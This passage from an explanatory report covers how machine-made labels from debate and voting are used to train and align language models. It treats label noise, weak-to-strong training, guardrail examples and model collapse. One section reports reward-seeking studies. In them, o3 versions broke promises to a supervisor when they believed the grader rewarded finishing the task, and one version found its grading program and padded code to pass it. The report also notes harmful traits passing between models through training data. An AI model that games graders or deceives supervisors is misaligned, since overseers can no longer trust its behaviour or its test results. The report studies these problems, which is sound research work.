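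Some labels can be checked against later events. A bank that labels a message "wants to close the account" can look up whether the customer closed it. The models could not have memorised the outcome, because it had not happened when they gave their labels, and the check does not depend on an annotator's opinion. *Unanimously Bullish* applies this kind of check to trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

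Checking labels against later outcomes takes time, and outcomes depend partly on luck. A sensible trading call can fail because of unforeseeable news, and if three models made the same call, all three fail together. A customer who wanted to close an account may also have changed their mind. Later outcomes therefore work best for comparing labelling methods over many items. Most labels, such as whether a summary matches an interview, have no later outcome to check them against.

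Mechanical checks are faster. A program can run code, redo a sum or search for a quotation, and it applies the same rule to every item. These checks are useful even after expert review. In the Colombian law benchmark, one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)" after several rounds of checking by people. The researchers found the error when they examined the questions that almost every model had missed. A short program that compares written-out numbers with figures would have found it immediately.

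A program checks only what it was written to check. In the Tangier debate, an exact search found both sides' quotations in the story, but one quotation was used to support a false claim about who was speaking. A project should therefore record what each check established, such as "the quotation exists", rather than treat the whole label as verified.

Having an expert review a random sample of unanimous items can catch errors that nobody anticipated. It is also the only one of these checks that directly tests the labels a project is most inclined to trust. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert review 100 products on which all 21 judges agreed with the generator's intended label, and the expert overturned none of the labels. That expert could see the panel's answer, but a second expert who could not see it also found nothing to overturn. Both experts were researchers on the project, so an outsider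 might have been stricter.

The result is good evidence that unanimity is a stronger sign of a correct label on plain factual items than in Kohli's main test. But finding no errors in a sample of 100 shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. The dataset has 4,612 unanimous products, so well over a hundred wrong labels could remain.

Reviewers who are less accurate than the models raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong and an expert misjudges 5% of all items. In a sample of 500, the expert will object to about 25 correct labels and find about five real errors. Counting all of these objections as errors would put the error rate at about 6%. Reviewers should therefore support each objection with evidence that others can check, such as a sentence in the source, a calculation or a rule in the guidelines, and the project should count only the objections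 that are confirmed. If several confirmed errors have something in common, such as rounded figures, the project can plant more errors of that kind to see how often the models miss them.

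## Training and aligning models on the labels

A student model can still learn the right rule from training data with thousands of wrong labels, as long as the errors don't follow a pattern, but even a few wrong labels in a test set can change which model scores highest.

### What random errors cost

Suppose 80% of the comments that contain a certain insult are toxic, compared with 20% of the comments that don't contain it. A student can learn from that gap of 60 percentage points. Now suppose the labeller gets a random 10% of the labels wrong, so that some toxic comments lose their label and some harmless ones gain it. In any group of comments where a share p is really toxic, the share labelled toxic becomes

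p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

where e is the error rate. The two groups now look 74% and 26% toxic. The gap has shrunk to 48 points, which is 1 − 2e, or 0.8, times its true size.

The pattern is still there, only fainter. Chance variation in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the student needs roughly

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many items to see the pattern equally clearly. This is a rule of thumb for two classes and for errors that are equally likely on every item.

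| Random errors | Signal left | Data needed | Correct labels that 50,000 such labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times | 40,500 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 32,000 |
| 12% | 0.76 | 1.7 times | 28,900 |
| 24% | 0.52 | 3.7 times | 13,500 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times | 2,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No amount is enough | 0 |

In Khan and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories, human judges were wrong 12% of the time and the GPT-4-Turbo judge 24% of the time. Labels with a 24% error rate can still be cheaper than expert annotation. If a debate costs $0.70 per item, the 3.7 labels needed to match the value of one correct label cost about $2.60, while three experts cost $14.25.

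The same arithmetic counts against debate when a project has plenty of unlabelled items. Suppose the budget covers 45,000 model calls, a single model is wrong 20% of the time, and a consensus debate with nine calls cuts that to 10%. The project can debate 5,000 items or label 45,000 items once:

5,000 × 0.8² = 3,200 and 45,000 × 0.6² = 16,200

The single labels are worth about five times as much. Debates that never went wrong would still be worth only 5,000 correct labels. If the errors are random and raw data is free, a project should label more items instead of labelling each one more carefully. Debate is worth its price in training data mainly when items are scarce or when it removes errors that more data would not remove. (Test labels are another matter, because each of them has to be right.)

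### What one-sided errors teach

A student model in effect learns the most common label among similar items. If the labeller gets 80% of plain insults right, a student that always picks the likelier label can get nearly all of them right.

The majority label can also be wrong, which can make the student worse than its labeller. Suppose a labeller finds 300 of 1,000 toxic comments and misses the other 700 at random. Even the plainest insults are then labelled "not toxic" 70% of the time, so a student that picks the likelier label will find none of the toxic comments. More data labelled this way will only make the student more certain that they are harmless.

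A project that has measured the labeller's misses on a trusted sample can correct for them by lowering the student's threshold for calling a comment toxic. If the labeller wrongly calls only 0.5% of harmless comments toxic, a comment with even a 10% chance of being labelled "toxic" is suspicious, and the project can set the threshold at 10% instead of 50%.

Machine labels for abuse often err in one direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhang that compared two kinds of older models. Models trained only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive. Those also trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many, which Zhang blames on safety training that rewards caution. Each kind of model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so rewording the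 prompt would not have fixed the problem.

Errors tied to a recognisable feature of the text, such as rounded figures, are even worse, because no threshold can correct them. The student model cannot distinguish such an error from a rule in the guidelines.

*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) shows how bad labels harm the models trained on them. The researchers had a model write 10,000 course reviews, each meant to express an opinion on one to three of 20 aspects, such as workload or pacing. A second model then scored how well each review supported its labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the reviews, the student models' score for finding aspects fell from 0.276 to 0.182, about what a trivial method achieves. Training on only the worst-supported labels made the student models perform very poorly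 on real feedback from two datasets, while dropping the poorly supported reviews reduced sentiment errors on one of the two. Such a check can remove the worst labels before training, though it doesn't make the remaining ones correct.

### How a student can surpass its labeller

A model trained on another model's labels can be more accurate than the model that produced them, because it averages over many items. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Horych in which three language models voted on whether texts showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Small classifiers trained only on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, and scored 5% to 9% higher than the language models that did the labelling. Part of that lead probably comes from the vote, since each classifier learned from the combined judgments of three models.

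A second explanation applies when the student is the stronger model. It may have already learned the task in pre-training, so the labels only have to show which task is meant. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. To study what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than they are, they used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new data, and trained a larger model on those labels. In their best-known experiment, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model and came close to GPT-3.5-level performance on language tasks. To get this result, they had to encourage GPT-4 during training to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with a label.

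They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on true labels. At 0% the student does no better than its labeller, and at 100% it matches the ceiling despite the wrong labels.

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) added a debate to this set-up. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argued over whether an answer was correct. Lang and colleagues used true labels to train a weaker model, Qwen-7B, to judge the answer with the help of the debate transcript. They trained four such labellers, each on a different set of debates, and then trained the strong model on the average of their predictions.

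| Test | Weak labeller without debate | Student of that labeller | Student of four labellers that read debates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

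On SciQ, the share of the gap recovered rose from 44% to 76%, but the gap was only 3.4 points wide. On AnthropicHH, where the task was to recognise the chatbot reply that people preferred, the method recovered 70% of a gap between 48.8% and 50.8%. All of those scores, including the one for training on true labels, are close to chance.

Most of the benefit also came from having four labellers. With one labeller reading one debate per item, the students scored at most 0.2 points higher than without debate. Using four labellers that all read the same debates improved scores only slightly more, so the variety of the arguments seems to matter. But Lang and colleagues did not test four labellers without debate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to averaging.

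The set-up is also artificial for a labelling project, because it uses up to 10,000 true labels to train the weak labeller, and anyone with those labels could train the strong model on them directly.

### Consensus labels compared with true answers

The most direct test of debate labels is to compare a model trained on them with one trained on true answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, using a method they call MACA. Three copies of a small model debate a mathematics problem to reach consensus, with one round of revision, and the majority's final answer becomes the label. Solutions that reach that answer count as good and the others as bad, even if the majority was wrong.

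Samanta and colleagues then used four methods to train the model on 1,500 problems from each dataset. The simplest is imitation, in which the model copies the good solutions. In GRPO, the model writes new solutions and earns a reward when the answer matches the label. DPO shows the model pairs of solutions, one good and one bad, and makes the good one more likely. KTO uses the same judgments without pairing them.

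The table gives the accuracy of a single answer after training with true answers and with debate labels. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MATH contains harder ones from competitions.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO, true | DPO, debate | KTO, true | KTO, debate | GRPO, true | GRPO, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7% | 17.1% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 19.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
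| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0% | 46.5% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9% | 38.4% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 39.2% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 66.3% | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 41.2% | 39.4% | 29.1% | 31.1% |
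| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9% | 76.3% | 77.7% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 66.9% |

Averaged over the eight rows, DPO reached 49.1% with true answers and 51.5% with debate labels, while GRPO reached 44.5% and 42.8%. Imitation left the models slightly worse than before with either kind of label. Across all four methods, debate labels gave better results in 17 of 32 comparisons, so the two kinds of label did about equally well.

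With KTO, debate labels have a much higher average than true answers, largely because two of the runs with true answers, both with Llama-3B, collapsed and left the model far worse than it started. Without Llama-3B, the two averages are close, at 47.0% and 47.6%.

The debate labels were not especially accurate either. In a sample of 2,226 solutions, those that agreed with the majority were right 68% of the time and those that disagreed were right 28% of the time. With true answers, that gap would be 100 percentage points instead of 40. By the rule of thumb for random errors, the debate labels should have been only as useful as about a sixth as many true answers. If true answers still gave hardly any advantage, the students were probably learning something that doesn't depend much on whether the labels are right.

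### How much of the gain is finishing the answer

One possible explanation is that the models learned to finish their answers within the length limit. Samanta and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, to save computing power. The grading program also counted only answers in a particular format. Small models often ran out of space or ignored the format.

GPQA tests graduate-level science with four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. Before training, Qwen-2B scored 0.5% and Llama-3B 0.7%, so they must almost never have given an answer that the scoring program could read. After training on mathematics, they scored 16.8% and 11.4%, which is still worse than guessing, although Samanta and colleagues present the improvement as generalization to a new field. With a limit of 512 tokens, each trained model scored 23.7%.

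A longer token limit could also improve accuracy more than training did. On MATH, training on three mathematics datasets raised Llama-3B's accuracy from 32.0% to 53.2%, while letting the untrained model write up to 512 tokens raised it to 60.8%. On GSM8K, the trained model's lead over the untrained one disappeared at 512 tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with Samanta and colleagues' estimate that better reasoning accounted for at least 69% of the improvement on each test and almost all of the improvement on MATH.

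Some of the improvement is real, since Qwen-2B still rose from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH with the limit removed entirely. One printed example shows how a student can overcome wrong labels. A driver has used 4 gallons in 100 miles and wants to know how far the car can go on a 12-gallon tank. Before training, two of three copies answered 48 miles and outvoted the third, which correctly answered 300. After training, all three answered 300.

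The experiment's headline results are therefore evidence only that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters can learn from their own debates to use ability they already have, and that true answers add little to this kind of training. They do not show that debate labels could replace true answers when the student has to learn something new. Strong models of late 2026 already finish their answers, so they have less to gain from such training.

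### Training on plain votes

If training on debate labels mostly helps a model use what it already knows, training on a majority vote might do the same for less money. To compare the two, Samanta and colleagues also trained on the majority vote among the three first answers, given before any discussion. The table shows single-answer accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
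|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 72.8% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Vote labels, GRPO | 50.9% | 50.5% | 81.2% | 54.3% |
| Vote labels, DPO | 42.3% | 74.4% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| Debate labels, DPO | 50.2% | 76.5% | 83.7% | 86.0% |

Training on vote labels with GRPO lowered Llama-3B's accuracy by 22 points and Llama-8B's by more than 13. Training on the same labels with DPO didn't lower accuracy in any test, so the losses were at least partly due to the training method.

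The fairer comparison is between the two DPO rows, where debate labels did better with all four models, and also on MATH. The average over both datasets was 59.4% with debate labels and 51.8% with vote labels. This is the best evidence so far that debate labels make better training data than votes. But the debate used six answers per problem and the vote only three. A vote among six might have narrowed the difference, since debate hardly beat voting in the equal-budget tests without training.

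### Students that beat the debate

A model trained on debate labels can also replace the debate. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) had three models debate mathematics problems, then trained a single model on the answers they agreed on. The debate prompt told each model to look for errors in its own solution and the other two, and to give a new reason if it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the school mathematics test, this prompt halved the rate at which models changed right answers to wrong ones.

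After training, six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus. They scored 2.4 points higher than the three-model debates, although each model answered alone. The smallest model gained the most, going from 42.0% to 55.9%. A project that labels large amounts of similar data could therefore run debates on a few thousand items and have a model trained on those debates label the rest with one call per item.

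Training did not help in every case. Qwen-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K after training, though its debates had scored 91.2%. Srivastava and colleagues read its training data and found too many shortcuts, which hurt the model on easy questions. The reward also favoured short answers, which may have made the problem worse. A correct answer can come with reasoning that is a poor example, so a project that trains on transcripts should check the reasoning as well as the labels.

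GRPO worked best in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, whereas DPO and KTO usually did better in Samanta and colleagues' work. The only finding common to both studies is that imitation was the weakest method. Srivastava and colleagues found that it left two of three models slightly worse than before training. Because the best method differed between the studies, a project will have to compare a few methods on trusted labels.

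They also found that training only on the problems on which the models had first disagreed scored an average of 4.4 points lower than training on all of them. Some of that difference may come from having fewer items, but the result still suggests that a project should keep the easy items its models agreed on at once, even though the debate added nothing to them. The paper's main results compare the students with the original models and with the debates, but not with students trained on true answers or plain votes, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from debating.

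### Debate as a filter for generated examples

Some projects have a rule but hardly any data. For example, a company might want a guardrail, a small classifier that checks whether its chatbot follows company policy. For guardrails like this, *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reverses the usual order by choosing the label first and then having a model write an example to fit it, preferably one close to the line between the two labels.

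Such examples often don't fit their intended label, so a debate checks them. One model, the advocate, always defends the intended label. Two judges read the example and the advocate's case, and both must accept the label within two rounds. Otherwise, the model that wrote the example receives their objections and tries again.

One policy said that a chatbot must send a special reply if a user repeats or rephrases a message three times. The model wrote a conversation to fit the label "no violation", in which a customer asks whether adding more parts to a combined bet raises the payout, whether it lowers the payout, and whether removing parts lowers it. One judge accepted the label. The other objected that these were all the same question in different words. In the second round, the judges swapped positions. The example went back for revision, and in the new version the customer's last question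 was about cashing out early.

Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini to write 1,000 examples for each of four policies and to serve as the judges. They then trained GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, on the examples. The table shows accuracy on test sets of 112 to 200 items that people had labelled.

| Model | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
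| GPT-4.1-nano before training | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano after training | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |

The student matched or beat its teacher on all four policies. Three of these results are practically ties, since two points on the repeated messages amount to about three conversations, but the lead on health advice is large. Writing an example of a given label may be easier for a model than classifying a text that somebody else wrote, and the student benefits from the easier task.

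Mazza and Levi also found that the student's accuracy on human labels fell from 85% to 58% when they skipped the debate check on its training examples. When the model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy was 53%. Lower accuracy without the debate check is to be expected, because errors are frequent when all the examples are near the line, and 1,000 examples are too few to average them out.

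Nobody tested having two judges read each example separately and reject it if they disagree. That check would take less compute than a debate and might catch most of the same mistakes. In nearly 70% of the debates about research plans, the judges agreed with the label from the start. Because GPT-5-mini served as the writer and both judges, examples based on its misreading of a policy would have passed every check.

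### From written principles to AI feedback

In alignment training, the labels describe how a model ought to behave, so there is often no answer to look up. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, showed that a model could supply many of these labels itself. People wrote a short list of principles. The model answered provocative questions, criticised and rewrote each answer using one of the principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

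The principles replace annotation guidelines and are similarly open to interpretation. If a principle says that a reply should be "considerate", the labels depend on the labelling model's interpretation of that word, and every student model trained on them learns the same interpretation. People still have to write the principles and check how the model applies them to real cases.

Developers now mix several kinds of feedback. Programs test code, models apply rubrics written by experts, and contractors still rate qualities such as warmth. Debate could replace the single model that compares replies or applies a rubric. The experiments with critics by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues are early versions of this, but they used mathematics, programming and puzzles, where the researchers knew the right answers.

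There is almost no evidence that this approach works for preferences. The AnthropicHH scores in Lang and colleagues' experiments stayed at chance level, and the small models that Choi and colleagues tested could not predict people's choices with or without discussion. Those failures may be due more to the models than to debate, but even a stronger model's labels would need to be checked against new answers from people.

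### Students that learn to please the grader

Training a model with rewards carries a risk even if every label is correct. The model may learn to work out what the grader rewards instead of learning the task, and it will behave the same way in either case as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies a programming job that the model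 could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader would reward. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The released o3 had safety training and may behave differently. A similar effect appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, which became more than twice as sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

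Grader-pleasing particularly weakens alignment training. Developers penalise a bad reply in the hope that the model will behave better in general, but a model optimised for approval may learn only that this grader objects to this behaviour in this situation. It may then still behave badly when there appears to be no grader, or a careless one. In that case, high scores on alignment tests are weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because those tests are graded too.

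More accurate labels give a student fewer mistakes to exploit, as the critic exploited them in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, but they can't show which of the two lessons the student has learned, because correct labels reward both equally. Asking the student doesn't work either. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, some models recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.5 wrote its code the way the users wanted because it thought the grader's stated preference was a trap.

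A project can at least keep its grading program, judge prompts and rubrics where the student can't read them. One version of o3 found the grading program among its files and added useless code because the program checked for it. The project should also test the student on work that the usual judge never sees, and have people review the results. These precautions matter when the student is a capable model that earns rewards over a long training run. A small classifier that sorts comments doesn't need them, because it can't represent a grader.

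### Machine labels in pre-training

Pre-training needs no labels for its main task, but developers use machine labels to prepare the training data. The labels help them filter out poor documents, adjust the mixture by subject or quality, and check text that models have written as extra training material.

Debating every document would be absurdly expensive. At 15,000 tokens a debate, a billion documents would take

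1,000,000,000 × 15,000 = 15 trillion tokens

which is as much text as some developers use to pre-train a model. By the usual estimates, a debater with 70 billion parameters would need about three times as much computation for this as it takes to pre-train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

Developers use small classifiers to copy a large model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024, one model, Llama 3 70B, rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, without any debate. A small classifier learned to predict these ratings and scored a collection of 15 trillion tokens. The developers kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the selected pages did considerably better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

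Debating a sample of 500,000 pages would take 7.5 billion tokens, which is affordable but probably a poor use of them. Web pages are plentiful, so having the model rate more pages once each would average out random errors with fewer tokens. But if the rating model undervalues fiction or informal advice, the classifier will discard millions of such pages. More ratings would not correct this bias, and neither would a debate among models that share it. A few hundred pages that people have rated, drawn from many kinds of writing, would be a better safeguard.

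Aperstein and Apartsin found that student models trained first on the machine-written reviews and then on real ones scored 0.784 on one set of real feedback, compared with 0.767 for models trained on real reviews alone. On the other set, the difference was only 0.002. They call the first step pre-training, but it used 10,000 short reviews and a single task, so it is weak evidence about web-scale training.

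Ray's suggestion that developers could pre-train larger models on debate labels goes beyond this evidence. In their published experiments, Lang, Samanta, Srivastava, Mazza and their colleagues each started with a model that someone else had already pre-trained on ordinary text, so it had learned most of what it knew before any debate labels were used. Each team used at most some tens of thousands of labelled items. A developer may have tried more in private.

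## When models trained on the labels produce the next labels

A student that needs only one call per item is an obvious choice for labelling the next batch of data. A newer student can then learn from those labels, and the cycle can repeat any number of times. Samanta and colleagues describe a positive feedback loop, in which better models hold better debates and so produce better labels. The loop can also make labels worse. In the earlier example, the labeller missed 70% of the toxic comments, and the student trained on its labels learned to find none of them. If that student labels the next batch, no comments in it will be labelled "toxic".

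### How a vote feeds on itself

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p each time. The majority of three independent answers is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.6, the vote is right 65% of the time. Suppose training on the vote makes the model's single answers as accurate as the vote was. Then p is 0.65 in the next round, and the vote is right 72% of the time. If p starts at 0.4, the vote is right 35% of the time in the first round and 28% in the second.

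| Rounds of training | Accuracy, starting at 60% | Accuracy, starting at 40% | Chance that three answers match (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 32% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 92% |

Agreement rises by exactly the same amount whether the model is heading for 100% or for zero, so it can't show which is happening.

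The example assumes that the answers are independent, that the student exactly matches the accuracy of the vote, and that training on one question doesn't affect the others. It also allows only two answers. With many possible labels, a model that is right 40% of the time can still improve if its wrong answers are spread across the other labels, because the right label then wins the vote.

With 101 answers instead of three, the majority vote is right 98% of the time for the better model and 2% of the time for the worse one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for questions with two possible answers, more votes can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Without outside labels, a team generally can't tell which questions those are.

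Most datasets contain both items that judges usually get right and items that they usually get wrong. In the earlier example of a panel with a shared weakness, each judge was right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which contained misleading text. Two rounds of training on three-way votes would raise overall accuracy from 70% to 80%, but accuracy on the misleading items would fall from 30% to 12%. Three answers to a misleading item would all be wrong 34% of the time at the start and 68% of the time after two rounds. If a project sent only disputed items to people, they would therefore review fewer of these errors after each round, even as overall accuracy improved.

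### Models trained on generated text

The best-known warning about repeatedly training models on model output concerns text that models write, not labels they attach to existing text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

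Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. Rare things disappear first. If an expression occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 generated sentences will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Over many generations, the text becomes less varied and errors accumulate.

This experiment replaced most or all of the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep it. The researchers pre-trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. The models got worse with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were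 added to the old ones.

Their mathematical analysis of a much simpler model shows why. If each round replaces the data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, round i has only a 1/i share of the training set and adds about 1/i² as much error as the first round:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total error can therefore never exceed about 1.64 times the error of the first round. Keeping old data doesn't always work this well in practice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still got slowly worse. In their language experiment, the original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the old data helped even though people hadn't written it.

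Researchers still disagree about collapse, partly because they define it differently. Shumailov and colleagues include the early loss of rare cases, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from round to round. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even a minimal share of generated text. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports a more hopeful result for generated data, with successive learners in a simplified model settling on a stable, structured dataset.

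A project that labels real comments is in a better position than any of these models because it gets fresh comments in every round. The comments stay varied, and only the labels can drift. When a model also writes the examples, as in Mazza and Levi's work on guardrails, the examples can lose variety too.

### Models trained on their own votes

The closest evidence on repeated labelling comes from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers matching its own majority vote. Each step takes a new vote, so a few hundred steps amount to a few hundred small rounds of relabelling. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems and small open models.

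In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained models could also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, which had supplied their first labels, so they had done more than copy those labels. The method did not help on graduate-level science questions, where the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

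With more problems and longer training, the gains can reverse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 17,398 competition problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. By the end, it wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This happened because the model was rewarded for agreeing with itself, which it could always do by giving the same answer to everything.

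In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. Some settings delayed it, but even with the most stable combination, their main model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The amount of data made a bigger difference. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The researchers think training on a small set changes how the model responds to those particular problems without changing its general behaviour.

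In one test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels were correct, yet the model's scores on other competition problems had improved. Better scores on a separate test are therefore weak evidence that the labels a model was trained on are correct.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training with five models on six sets of questions, which gives a rough idea of how often it works. Ordinary vote training improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rose from 22.0% to 33.6% on one set of competition problems but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a broader set of mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues' own method, which changes the model less when the vote is close, reached 45.3% on the broader set,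 so better training can prevent some failures.

Training a model on its own labels can't supply a right answer that the model rarely gives. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves, for a simplified version of this training, that a model with too little encouragement to explore almost always settles on the answer it favoured at the start. An extra reward for rare answers can keep the right one among the model's replies, where an outside checker could still find it, but can't make it the majority answer if the reward treats all answers alike. In the paper's experiment on mathematics problems, such a reward preserved more right answers among the model's replies but made its single answers less accurate.

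### Traits and preferences that pass to the student

Model-generated data can also pass on a model's traits without containing anything a person would recognise as an error. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano in a prompt that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful behaviour passed from one model to another in a similar way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different base models.

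This work concerns generated data, and a bare label such as "toxic" holds far less information than a list of numbers, so it would probably transmit less of a trait. Training students on whole debate transcripts gives them much more material, and checking the transcripts for false statements would not remove such a trait. Using a student with a different base model from the debaters is a more promising precaution.

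Model judges can also be biased when they label a student's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) trained students on text written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the students. In most comparisons, the judge favoured the student trained on its own output. Samanta and colleagues mention this bias as a weakness of training with model judges. Over repeated rounds, it could make each new student look better than the last because the student has moved closer to the judge's style. A model that helped produce the training data should therefore not judge whether the student has improved.

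### Why the risk may be smaller than it sounds

The experiments that ended in collapse mostly left out steps that a sensible project would take. For generated text, developers can keep the original data and remove bad examples. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) lists other remedies from earlier work, such as prompts that produce more varied examples and detectors that help select more human-like text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that simple correctness checks on generated examples can matter as much as having more examples.

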